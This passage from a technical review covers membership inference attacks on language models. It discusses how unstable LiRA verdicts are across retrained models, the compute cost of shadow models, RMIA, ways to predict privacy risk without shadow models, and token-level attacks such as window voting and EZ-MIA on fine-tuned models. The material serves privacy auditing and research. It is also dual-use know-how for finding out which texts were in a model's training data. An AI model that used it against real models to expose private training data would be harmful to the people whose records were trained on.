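This seems to conflict with the OLMo 2 experiment, in which Banaei and colleagues found that timing made little difference to the final model. But they inserted all their documents late in pre-training, during the last 50 billion tokens, whereas Hayes and colleagues compared texts from the whole run.

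The texts most vulnerable to the attack also tended to be longer. The researchers found this by comparing the 1,000 members that LiRA identified most confidently with the 1,000 that it most confidently got wrong and the 1,000 whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. Length probably helps because the loss is averaged over more tokens. If training lowers every token's loss by the same amount and the losses vary independently, the average loss of a text four times as long has half the standard deviation, so the same shift is twice as large relative to the noise.

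The most vulnerable texts also tended to contain more words that are rare in the rest of the corpus, and more often included characters or words that the model's vocabulary could not represent. This resembles the finding that unusual images are the easiest to detect. But these groups are the tiny extremes of a set of millions, so they don't show how strongly length or rare words affect the vulnerability of an ordinary text. Earlier work had found that longer texts are also easier to extract, although a high LiRA score did not make extraction likely in these models.

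### The flip rate

The AUC and the TPR average over many texts, but a tester often needs a verdict on a single text. Hayes and colleagues asked how often that verdict would change if the developer retrained the model on the same data.

The researchers trained 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same 524,288 texts. The only deliberate difference between the targets was the random seed, which determined the order of the texts. Another 524,288 texts served as non-members for every target. The researchers used the same 128 shadow models to attack every target, but set a separate threshold for each target to give the intended false-positive rate, as a tester attacking only that model would.

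The *flip rate* of a text is the chance that two of these targets, picked at random, lead to opposite verdicts. If the attack accuses a text in a share $q$ of all possible retrainings, then

$$\text{flip} = 2q(1-q)$$

because the verdicts differ when the attack accuses the text in one model and clears it in the other, which can happen in two ways. A text that the attack always accuses, or never accuses, has a flip rate of 0. The maximum is 0.5, when the attack accuses the text in half of the retrainings. A text that the attack accuses in one retraining out of ten has a flip rate of 0.18.

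With a limited number of targets, a text whose true share is one half will rarely get an exactly even split. The researchers therefore called a verdict a coin flip if a standard statistical test did not reject $q = 0.5$ at the 5% significance level. For 127 targets, this includes any text that the attack labels a member in 52 to 75 of them, which corresponds to an estimated flip rate of at least 0.487.

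The "coin flip" label is slightly generous, because a text that the attack would classify as a member in 40% of retrainings would still get the label nearly half the time. The researchers use the broader label "highly unstable" for texts with a flip rate of at least 0.4, meaning that the attack classifies them as members for about 28% to 72% of the target models.

### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

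The attack's average performance was consistent across the 127 targets, with an AUC of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. This AUC is higher than in the one-epoch experiments on the recommended amount of text, because 524,288 texts are only about a thirtieth of what the Chinchilla law recommends for a model of this size.

The verdicts on individual members were much less consistent:

| FPR | Members caught (TPR) | Members with coin-flip verdicts | Share of true positives that were coin flips | Share of true positives with flip rate of 0.4 or more |
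|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 21.6% |
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 15.4% | 42.2% |
| 1% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 33.5% | 67.8% |
| 2% | 23.5% | 18.4% | 38.2% | 74.3% |
| 10% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 81.5% |

At an FPR of 2%, the attack was about as likely as not to flag 18.4% of members, depending on the target model. For any one target, it flags about half of these, or roughly 9% of all members. These flagged texts make up almost two fifths of the 23.5% of members that the attack identifies.

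The attack's decisions were far more consistent for non-members, and only 0.03% of them were coin flips at the same FPR. Part of this gap follows from how the researchers set the threshold. If the attack flags 2% of non-members as members in every target model, at most about 5% of non-members can be flagged in 41% or more of the targets. The threshold isn't tied to members' scores in the same way, and many of those scores lie close to it.

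The attack's verdicts were less stable for larger models. In a parallel experiment with 125 target models of 140 million parameters each, 8.3% of members had coin-flip verdicts at a false positive rate of 2%. That was less than half the share for the larger model, although the attack also detected fewer members.

The researchers printed extracts from some texts inside and outside the training data of the 140-million-parameter models. An advertisement for personal trainers was a clear and fairly stable member, and a description of a strategy game was a clear and stable non-member. A news item about a tennis player's new coach was unstable because its IN and OUT curves overlapped heavily and its scores fell near the threshold. For the larger models, the researchers found no member that was both clear and stable at an FPR of 1%, even when they allowed flip rates of up to 0.2.

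Many members have low flip rates, but mostly because the attack consistently misses them. At an FPR of 2%, about a quarter of members had flip rates below 0.1. The true positive counts imply that at least 70% of this group were almost never flagged as members.

For the same reason, the flip rate can make accusations at very low false-positive rates look more reliable than they are. If the attack accuses a member in one target out of ten, the flip rate is only 0.18, but a second target would contradict nine out of ten of those accusations. A more direct measure is the chance that a second target confirms a correct accusation:

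$$1 - \frac{\text{average flip rate of members}}{2 \times \text{TPR}}$$

The researchers report how many members fall into each range of flip rates. Using the lowest value in each range gives an average flip rate of at least 0.079 at an FPR of 0.1%. The TPR is 7.3% at that FPR, so attacking a second target would confirm at most 46% of the correct accusations. At an FPR of 2%, the limit is 49%.

When Hayes and colleagues also recalculated the AUC without the true positives that were coin flips, it fell from 0.752 to 0.693. The average TPR between FPRs of 0.01% and 10% fell from 31.5% to 19.1%. No real attack could produce the lower ROC curve, because a tester with a single target cannot tell which accusations are unstable.

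### What an unstable accusation is worth

Hayes and colleagues argue that a correct accusation with a flip rate near 0.5 is correct by luck. A tester can truthfully report having identified a member of one model's training set, but cannot claim that the method reliably detects that text. They think reliable detection is what matters for judging membership inference as a scientific procedure.

They go further and compare such an accusation, as evidence, to a coin toss. For a tester who wants to know whether a text was in one model's training data, that comparison goes too far. The weight of an accusation depends on how often the attack would accuse the same text if it were a non-member. Suppose the attack accuses a text in 50% of the models trained on it and in 2% of the models trained without it. An accusation is then 25 times as likely if the text is a member, which makes it strong evidence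 of membership even though the attack misses the text in half of the models trained on it.

The instability weakens non-member verdicts much more than member verdicts. In the same example, the attack labels the text a non-member for 50% of the models trained on it and 98% of the others, so a non-member verdict only halves the odds that the text was in the training data. An auditor could not use that verdict to show that a developer had not trained on the text.

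The 2% in this example is an assumption, and the experiment provides no way to check it for any particular text. All 127 targets were trained on the same half of the pool, so each text was a member for all of them or for none. A threshold that wrongly flags 2% of non-members on average may wrongly flag some texts much more often. Measuring this would require some targets trained with each text and some without it.

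Some of the instability may also reflect real differences between the models. Changing the seed changes the order of the training texts, so a text that comes near the end of one run may come near the beginning of another. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the verdicts change. If they are right, when the attack flags a text in one run and misses it in another, both results could accurately reflect how much each model retained.

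The results also depend on which shadow models the attacker trains, but the experiment did not measure this variation. An attacker usually has one fixed target but could have trained a different set of shadow models. Measuring this variation with 128 independent sets of 128 models would take 16,384 shadow models, about four times as many as the researchers trained for the rest of the paper. They expect the results would be similarly unstable, because so many members' scores lie close to the threshold.

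They also did not measure flip rates on models trained with the recommended amount of text. LiRA has a lower AUC on those models, so the IN and OUT curves probably overlap even more, and its correct membership predictions are unlikely to be more stable.

### The per-token test at this scale

In all these experiments, LiRA used only the average loss of each text. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting, which is reasonable for attacks that also use only the average loss. But the likelihood-ratio test is optimal only for the score it uses, so the AUC of 0.7 is not a limit on attacks that use each token's loss separately. On the fine-tuned Pythia model, Rossi and colleagues identified about seven times as many members at the lowest FPR by using per-token losses instead of the average.

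No published study appears to have run the per-token likelihood-ratio test on models pre-trained at this scale. Wang and colleagues left even standard LiRA out of their benchmark because pre-training the shadow models would have cost too much.

The closest work on pre-trained models is *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, which scores each token separately and then averages the scores. It uses a single ready-made reference model, so it cannot estimate separate IN and OUT distributions for each token. On the test sets Duan and colleagues built for Pythia, it did better than the older attack that subtracts one reference model's loss, and it used a similar amount of compute.

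The improvement is hard to interpret because word counts alone can partly separate members from non-members in some versions of these test sets. The reference model was also a poor substitute for a true shadow model, which outsiders cannot obtain for the open language models tested.

Anyone who kept the models from Hayes and colleagues' experiments could run the per-token test without further training, but its parameters would be hard to estimate. For a text of 400 tokens, the tester would have to estimate 400 IN means, 400 OUT means and a covariance matrix with 80,200 distinct entries from about 128 loss vectors.

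LiRA's AUC of 0.68 with the average loss corresponds to a separation of 0.66 standard deviations between members and non-members. A rough calculation of what the token losses would need to match this assumes that they are uncorrelated and have equal, known variances, so that only their means need estimating. With 64 IN models and 64 OUT models, errors in the estimated means would give the log-ratio a standard deviation of about 3.5 for a text on which training had no effect. To reach an AUC of 0.68 despite this noise, the token losses would need a true separation of about 1.6 standard deviations, enough for an AUC of 0.87 if the means were known exactly.

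The per-token test would therefore do better only if a single exposure changed a text's token losses very unevenly, so that averaging hid most of the evidence. That may happen with texts that contain a few rare names or numbers, and less so with ordinary web pages. A tester could also reduce the noise by averaging the losses within blocks of tokens, as Rossi and colleagues did in some of their tests. With eight blocks per text, the standard deviation in this calculation falls from 3.5 to 0.5, but any effect on a single token is again averaged with the losses of the 49 other tokens in its block.

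## What hundreds of shadow models cost, and how few will do

Hayes and colleagues could run the likelihood-ratio attack on pre-trained language models because their models were small. The usual estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

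The table applies this formula to two of the model sizes that Hayes and colleagues trained and to a much larger model. The last column gives the time that training the 128 shadow models would take on a single Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip. This estimate is based on the assumption in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) that the chip sustains 40% of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

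| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations, one model | Operations, 128 models | A100 time, 128 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 28 days |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²² | 4 years |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 years |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The shadow models for one 70-billion-parameter target would need 1.6 times as many. Newer flagship models have probably used more compute than Grok 4, because the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The 70-billion-parameter row is realistic for an openly released model, since Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B took just under 10²⁵ operations to train.

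Training compute rises steeply with model size because larger models also train on more text. Under the Chinchilla guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes $120N^2$, so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much compute. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table trains on about 214 tokens per parameter, which takes more than ten times the compute it would need under that guideline.

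### What the texts share

All the texts in a pool share the same shadow models, so the compute needed for training does not depend on how many of those texts the tester checks.

The attack still has to compute each text's loss under every model, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. For one text of 400 tokens, the target and 128 shadow models, each with 140 million parameters, need about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, which take a tenth of a second on an A100. The whole pool is twice the size of each training set, so scoring it takes $2 \times N \times 2D = 4ND$ operations per model, two thirds as many as training.

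To test a text from outside the pool, the tester must use the offline attack or train more models. Reusing shadow models for a target with a different size or training recipe weakens the comparison, so a developer choosing between ten recipes would need ten sets of shadow models.

Keeping the loss of every token takes very few resources compared with training the shadow models. For the pool of 14 million texts behind the 140-million-parameter experiment, the token losses of all 128 models would fill about 2.9 terabytes, compared with 7 gigabytes for the averages. Inverting a covariance matrix for each text would take about 10¹⁵ operations in total, about 300,000 times fewer than training the models. The vector test takes more compute mainly because it needs extra shadow models, even when the IN and OUT groups share a covariance matrix.

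### What each extra model adds

Hayes and colleagues measured how LiRA improves with more shadow models, using the 140-million-parameter design and 7 million training texts. Each attack used equal numbers of IN and OUT models. Going from 1 to 8 of each raised the AUC by 13.3%, going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2%.

These percentages understate the early gains, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.678 with 64 IN models, which implies about 0.63 with eight and 0.56 with one. The margin over guessing therefore more than doubled between 2 and 16 shadow models in total, from 0.06 to 0.13, then grew by about a third between 16 and 128, to 0.18. On average, the first 14 additional models each added about 0.005 to the AUC, and the next 112 each added about 0.0004. Going from 256 to 512 models added only about 0.001 and took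 another 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

The TPR at a low FPR may keep rising after the AUC has levelled off. On image classifiers, Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA with 8, 16, 32 and 64 shadow models and found that the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of models. If the trend continues, going from 128 to 256 models would raise the TPR by about 17%. An auditor who wants to rank a whole corpus by risk can use fewer shadow models than one who wants to identify a few members with high confidence.

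### Comparing a text with other texts

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) presents the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), designed for testers who can train only a few shadow models. LiRA uses shadow models to estimate both the typical loss on a text and how much that loss varies. RMIA uses them to estimate only the typical loss, and judges whether the target model's departure from it is unusual by comparing it with the departures for other texts.

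Suppose a tester wants to know whether the target $\theta$ trained on text $x$. RMIA draws another text, $z$, from the same kind of data and asks how much more probable the target would be if $x$ had been in its training set than if $z$ had been there instead. Bayes' rule turns this into a ratio that the tester can compute:

$$LR(x,z) = \frac{\Pr(\theta \mid x)}{\Pr(\theta \mid z)} = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta)\,/\,\Pr(x)}{\Pr(z \mid \theta)\,/\,\Pr(z)}$$

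Here $\Pr(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the target gives to $x$, and $\Pr(x)$ is the average probability that the shadow models give to it. The tester repeats the comparison for every text in a population $Z$, and the score is the share of comparisons that reach a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\Lambda_{\text{RMIA}}(x) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \mathbf{1}\big[LR(x,z) \ge \gamma\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

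Texts A and B from the LiRA example illustrate this. On text A, the target's loss is 2.85 and the shadow models' average is 2.9, halfway between the IN and OUT means. On text B, the target's loss is 2.0 and the shadow models' average is 1.95. The target therefore gives A about 1.05 times its usual per-token probability and B about 0.95 times. If 900 of 1,000 population texts have ratios below 1.05 and 450 have ratios below 0.95, then with $\gamma = 1$ text A scores 0.90 and text B scores 0.45. RMIA ranks A above B, as LiRA does.

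With $\gamma = 1$, the score is the fraction of population texts whose ratios are no higher than that of $x$. If $x$ is a non-member from the same source as the population, its ratio is a random draw from the same distribution as theirs, so it will exceed 99% of them about 1% of the time. Flagging texts that score at least 0.99 therefore gives an FPR of about 1%, and choosing this threshold requires no known members.

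The population affects how RMIA ranks texts only by creating ties. Every comparison for a given text uses the same ratio, $\Pr(x \mid \theta)/\Pr(x)$, so a text with a higher ratio can never score lower. The population only converts the ratio into a scale with a known false-positive rate. Consistent with this, when Hayes and colleagues dropped the population and used the ratio alone against a model with 10 million parameters, the AUC hardly changed.

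### Where RMIA wins and loses

Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested RMIA on images and tabular data. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten target models.

| Shadow models | RMIA, AUC | LiRA, AUC | RMIA, TPR at 0.01% FPR | LiRA, TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.532 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.640 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.670 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 254 | 0.723 | 0.720 | 4.3% | 3.4% |

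In the first three rows, RMIA used only OUT models, so the tester could have trained them before knowing which pictures to check. LiRA had the advantage of IN models in every row except the first. Increasing the number of models from four to 254 raised RMIA's AUC only slightly, but raised its TPR at a low FPR by about half.

The gap between the two attacks is smaller on language models. Hayes and colleagues compared them on a 140-million-parameter model. With four IN and four OUT models, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64 of each, LiRA reached 0.678 and RMIA 0.658. RMIA did better from 4 IN models up to about 16, where the two performed equally. LiRA did better with one or two IN models, the opposite of the result on images.

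RMIA with eight models in total therefore gets about 80% of the margin over guessing that LiRA gets with 128, using a sixteenth of the training compute. Adding more models improves RMIA little, probably because it ignores how much the loss on each text varies between models. A target loss 0.05 below average is weak evidence of membership if the loss on that text usually varies by 0.2, but strong evidence if it varies by 0.02. RMIA gives both texts the same score, while LiRA scores them differently once it has enough models to estimate each variance.

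RMIA also needs a large population to work at very low false-positive rates (FPRs). With 10,000 population texts, the score can take at most 10,001 values, so the tester cannot set an FPR much below 0.01%. Hayes and colleagues got useful results at lower rates by enlarging the population to up to 300,000 texts, but LiRA with 128 shadow models still had a higher true-positive rate at low FPRs.

LiRA lost its advantage when the tester had only OUT models. With about 64 of them per text, offline RMIA had a higher AUC and TPR at low FPRs than offline LiRA on the model with 10 million parameters. RMIA is therefore probably the better choice for a tester who receives new texts after training the shadow models.

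### One closely matched model

The quality of the shadow models can matter more than their number. In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted documents during the last 50 billion tokens of training and tested several comparison models, one at a time. Each document's score was the difference between its average loss under the comparison model and under the target.

| Comparison model | AUC |
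|---|---|
| None (target's loss alone) | 0.519 |
| Published checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 |
| Same last stage with the data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Twin with the data in the same order | 0.767 |

A tester with the public recipe could obtain the model in the third row, but not the twin. That model had 92% of the twin's margin over guessing, and at an FPR of 1% its TPR was 3.7%, against 3.8% for the twin. Banaei and colleagues point out that offline LiRA produces exactly this ranking when it uses a single OUT model and the same variance for every document.

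One comparison model was enough here because the comparison models differed little from one another. The loss difference between two versions with different data orders had a standard deviation of 0.0075 per token on documents that neither had trained on. This variation between models accounts for about 12% of the variance in the measured effect of training on a document, and averaging over more models could remove only that part. Most of the remaining variation came from the inserted documents changing the model's loss on other documents by different amounts.

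Hayes and colleagues gained much more from extra models, but they trained each model on a different random half of the pool. The OLMo 2 models all started the last stage from the same checkpoint and trained on the same texts apart from the inserted documents. Sharing a checkpoint also saves compute, because the last stage was 50 billion tokens after 4 trillion tokens of pre-training, and repeating only that stage takes about an eightieth of the compute needed to repeat everything.

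The same shortcut would reduce the largest figure in the first table. Repeating the last eightieth of training 128 times for the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 10²⁵ operations, or 1.6 times the original run instead of 128 times. No published study appears to have tried this at that size. It would work only for texts that the model first saw in the last stage, and only for a tester who had the checkpoint and a close copy of the data. The OLMo 2 comparison model used the developer's exact data mixture, so an outsider who had to reconstruct the mixture would probably do worse.

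### Predicting the attack's success from the target's own losses

Developers often want one figure for a whole model, for instance to compare training recipes, rather than a verdict on any particular text. Dodd and colleagues (ICML 2026) estimate LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from only the target's losses on its own training data and on held-out test data, so they don't need to train any shadow models.

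Their method starts from the two ways LiRA can detect a member. Training on an example can make the model's loss on it much less variable, so the IN curve is narrower than the OUT curve. Training can also shift the mean loss without changing the spread.

Image classifiers show mainly the change in spread. Some pictures have a high loss in any model that did not train on them and a reliably tiny loss in any model that did. LiRA identifies these pictures most easily when they are members. They also create a gap between the target's member and non-member losses, because many non-members have a high loss and very few members do. Dodd and colleagues measure this gap by setting a threshold that only 0.1% of members' losses exceed and calculating the share of non-members above it.

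If 8% of non-members were above the threshold, about 8% of members would also have been above it without training, and training must have moved nearly all of them below it. For a given number of shadow models, LiRA detects a roughly constant fraction of these members, and this fraction grows with the number of shadow models. For 128 shadow models, the researchers' fit gives 0.748, so the predicted TPR would be about 6%.

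They tested this on 37 combinations of dataset and network, checking the predictions against LiRA with 64 shadow models. The root-mean-square error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when they predicted LiRA's TPR by running RMIA with two shadow models and 8.6 when they used the gap between training and test accuracy. When they left out one dataset at a time and predicted its results from the others, their method's error rose to 6.4 points. It still ranked the networks well within each dataset, which is enough for choosing between recipes.

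### The same prediction for language models

In five GPT-2-style language models with 10 million to 1,018 million parameters, however, Dodd and colleagues found that a text's IN and OUT losses varied by about the same amount. This fits Rossi and colleagues' finding that a shared variance usually works better on text. Members' losses are slightly lower on average, but there is no missing group of high-loss texts to count, so Dodd and colleagues predict LiRA's TPR from the AUC of the plain loss-threshold attack.

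The researchers trained each model on about 524,000 texts from C4 and checked the predictions by running LiRA with 127 shadow models. The typical error was 1.8 percentage points. They estimate that the shadow models for the largest target took 932 hours on an A100, while computing the target's losses took 4.9 hours.

An error of 1.8 points is large when the TPR is small. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment with a 302-million-parameter model and the same number of texts, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 7.3%, so an error of this size would be about a quarter of the result. The researchers also fitted the line to the same five models on which they measured the error. The larger models had far less text per parameter than developers normally use, so the experiment provides little evidence about models trained on the recommended amount.

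The prediction may also fail to carry over from one corpus to another. Because texts differ in difficulty, the plain loss attack captures only part of LiRA's separation between members and non-members. In Dodd and colleagues' analysis the two are related by

$$d_{\text{loss}} = \frac{d_{\text{LiRA}}}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of difficulty between texts and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of one text's loss between training runs.

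Suppose LiRA has an AUC of 0.68, a separation of 0.66, and $\sigma_w$ is 0.1. The loss attack would have an AUC of 0.54 on a varied corpus with $\sigma_b = 0.5$ and 0.58 on a more uniform corpus with $\sigma_b = 0.2$. Both models would be equally vulnerable to LiRA, but a line fitted on one corpus would give the wrong risk for the other. All five GPT-2-style models used the same corpus, so their results cannot reveal this problem.

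Dodd and colleagues repeated the test on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on samples of the Pile. LiRA would have needed too much compute, so they predicted the TPR of RMIA run with four shadow models, with a typical error of 2.4 points. The result shows that the loss attack's AUC tracks RMIA's success on a second corpus, but not how well a line fitted on C4 would predict LiRA's success on the Pile.

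To choose between the AUC and the count of high-loss non-members as a predictor, a developer compares the shape of the non-members' losses with a Gaussian that has the members' spread. The mismatch is scored from 0 to 1, and the researchers recommend the AUC when the score is 0.5 or less. The GPT-2-style models scored between 0.05 and 0.07, so the AUC almost certainly suits them better. The image classifiers scored between 0.35 and 0.89, so the rule selects the AUC for some of them too. Across 83 models, including some with a defence against membership inference, the rule gave an error of 6.0 points, compared with 7.4 for always using the count.

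### Predicting risk from the weights alone

Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tried to estimate a model's privacy risk without any data. They work on models that researchers train inside secure facilities for sensitive records, such as health data. Staff must check each model before releasing it, and they may have many models to check and no time to train shadow models for each.

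Their method uses the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. One summary of these values is the *stable rank*, the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 12/9, or about 1.3, because one direction dominates. Preen and Smith expected a high stable rank to indicate spare capacity for memorising training examples.

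Preen and Smith trained 44 small networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on a table of numerical data, and attacked each network using LiRA with 64 shadow models. The rank correlation between stable rank and LiRA's AUC was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on the table. For the gap between training and test accuracy, the correlations with AUC were 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on the table. Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank may mostly reflect the size of the network, since larger matrices have higher stable rank. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with LiRA's AUC.

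Stable rank was a poor predictor of the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with a correlation of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on the tabular data. Another summary, which combines the scale of the singular values with the shape of their distribution, had more consistent correlations of −0.55 and −0.41. Together with the accuracy gap, it explained only 19% and 16% of the variation in the logarithm of the TPR. The researchers did not test their fitted predictions on new networks, and none of the 88 networks was a language model. For now, the method might help staff decide which models to attack first, but it cannot replace the attacks.

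### Neighbours in place of shadow models

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* keeps the offline likelihood-ratio test but replaces its OUT models with similar examples. The tester finds or generates pictures that resemble the one under test, queries the target model on them, and uses the mean and variance of their scores in place of those of the OUT distribution. The test scores each picture separately, so a developer who wants a model-wide figure has to run it on many known members and non-members.

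Choosing the neighbours is difficult. Neighbours that are too different are little help in judging how hard the picture is to classify, but if they are too similar, training on the picture will also have improved the model's scores on them, which hides the evidence of membership. The paper's best version creates neighbours with an image generator and scores them with an early checkpoint of the target, saved before it had memorised much.

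They tested it on 64 classifiers with 500 canaries, mislabelled to encourage memorisation. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10. The baseline is an earlier method that also uses a single model but does not adjust for the difficulty of each picture.

| Training method | Baseline | Neighbours | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| RelaxLoss, which makes members' and non-members' losses more alike | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
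| Differentially private training | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

The attack using neighbours achieved most of LiRA's success on undefended classifiers but much less of it on defended ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several image generator settings and several checkpoints, then reported the best results.

They left language models to future work. A similar idea, the altered-copies attack that Duan and colleagues ran on the largest Pythia model, did little better than guessing. That attack did not use an early checkpoint, which a developer auditing its own language model would usually have. But with a single pass over the training data, the neighbours would have to match a text's difficulty very closely, because even a rewording that barely changes the meaning could change the loss more than a single exposure did in the OLMo 2 experiment.

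## Attacks that read token losses without training many models

The per-token likelihood-ratio test needs dozens of shadow models because it estimates how much the loss on each token of each text usually varies. A tester with one comparison model cannot measure that variation and needs a general rule about which tokens give reliable evidence. Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 use such rules. On fine-tuned models, they keep much of the gain from looking at tokens separately, but on pre-trained models that gain mostly disappears when members and non-members come from the same distribution.

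Fine-tuned models are easier targets than pre-trained ones because developers usually train them on each text several times. The base model is also often public, so the tester can use it for comparison instead of training another model.

### Votes from short windows

Chen and colleagues subtract the fine-tuned model's loss on each token from the base model's loss on it:

$$\Delta_j = \ell_j^{\text{base}} - \ell_j^{\text{target}}$$

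A positive $\Delta_j$ means that fine-tuning improved the prediction. The largest improvements fall on words that members and non-members share. The two groups differ most clearly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts *worse* than the base model does, where members' losses tend to rise less. The researchers suggest that the model takes probability from other words when it learns the domain's vocabulary, and that training on a text limits this effect on that text.

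Their attack, window-based comparison, adds up $\Delta_j$ over every run of $w$ neighbouring tokens and records only whether the sum is positive. For a text of $T$ tokens, the score is the share of windows with a positive sum:

$$V(w) = \frac{1}{T-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-w+1} \mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\Delta_j > 0\right]$$

The final score averages $V(w)$ over ten window sizes between 2 and 40 tokens, most of them short. The invented example below uses windows of two tokens.

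| | $\Delta$ for six tokens | Average | Positive windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Non-member | −0.1, −0.2, 5.0, −0.1, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.70 | 2 of 5 |

A single domain-specific word gives the non-member the higher average, but it can affect only the two windows that contain it. Very short windows are noisy, and long windows are more likely to contain an extreme token. Windows of three or four tokens generally worked best.

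Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B for three epochs on 10,000 texts from each dataset. Across six sets of synthetic textbook and web-style passages, the window attack had an average AUC of 0.826 and an average TPR of 15.8% at an FPR of 1%. Dividing the average loss under one model by the average loss under the other gave an AUC of 0.754 and a TPR of 6.9%. The non-members were held-out texts from the same datasets, and a classifier given only the words had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.50, so a difference in the kind of text cannot explain the result.

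Most of the gain comes from ignoring the size of each difference. On one dataset, replacing the votes with the sums themselves lowered the AUC from 0.837 to 0.705, nearly the same as the 0.703 for the ratio of average losses. The attack also needs fairly long texts. Shortening them from 512 tokens to 64 reduced the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 13.5% to 1.9%.

The choice of comparison model also matters. Replacing the true base model with a Pythia model half its size lowered the AUC from 0.837 to 0.774. Using GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from another family, lowered it to 0.673, slightly below the 0.685 of the ratio of average losses. Comparing token by token is less useful when the two models differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

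### Tokens the model gets wrong

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model does not rank first. Training pushes up a model's score for the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. The push is 19 times as strong at $p = 0.05$ as at $p = 0.95$, so training on a text should leave its clearest trace on tokens that the model predicts poorly.

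Their attack, EZ-MIA, divides the total improvement on these tokens by the total deterioration:

$$\text{EZ} = \frac{\sum_{j \in E} \max(\Delta_j, 0)}{\sum_{j \in E} \max(-\Delta_j, 0)}$$

where $E$ is the set of wrongly predicted tokens. If the model had mispredicted all six tokens in the example above, the member would score 1.1/0.1 = 11 and the non-member 5.0/0.8 = 6.25. Unlike the window vote, this score still depends on the size of the extreme value. If the non-member's domain word had improved by 10 instead of 5, its score would be 12.5 and the ranking would reverse.

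The researchers checked their premise by counting how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this happened for 69% of the wrongly predicted tokens in members and 52% of those in non-members. For correctly predicted tokens, the figures were 32% and 28%.

The attack uses the same two models as an attack that compares average losses, and queries each once, so the table directly measures how much the token losses add. It shows the TPR at 1% FPR on 128-token texts, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each dataset.

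| Target | Dataset | Average loss compared with base | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all weights tuned | WikiText (Wikipedia) | 5.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2, all weights tuned | AG News (short news items) | 2.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-2, all weights tuned | XSum (news articles) | 14.7% | 82.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | WikiText | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | AG News | 3.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | XSum | 5.5% | 17.6% |

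LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which limits how much the model can memorise. On XSum, the attack caught 82.6% of members when the researchers tuned all of GPT-2's weights, but 1.5% when they used LoRA. For Llama-2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. The GPT-2 result also suggests that XSum's members and non-members were similar kinds of text, because otherwise adapting to the members' kind should have produced a gap between them under LoRA as well.

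This protection from LoRA may come with worse text prediction. Chen and colleagues found that a LoRA version of their Pythia model had a window-attack AUC of 0.634 instead of 0.837, but a worse perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 3.88 instead of 3.49.

EZ-MIA is least reliable on short texts. In one experiment, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A short text has few wrongly predicted tokens, so the denominator of the fraction can be close to zero by chance.

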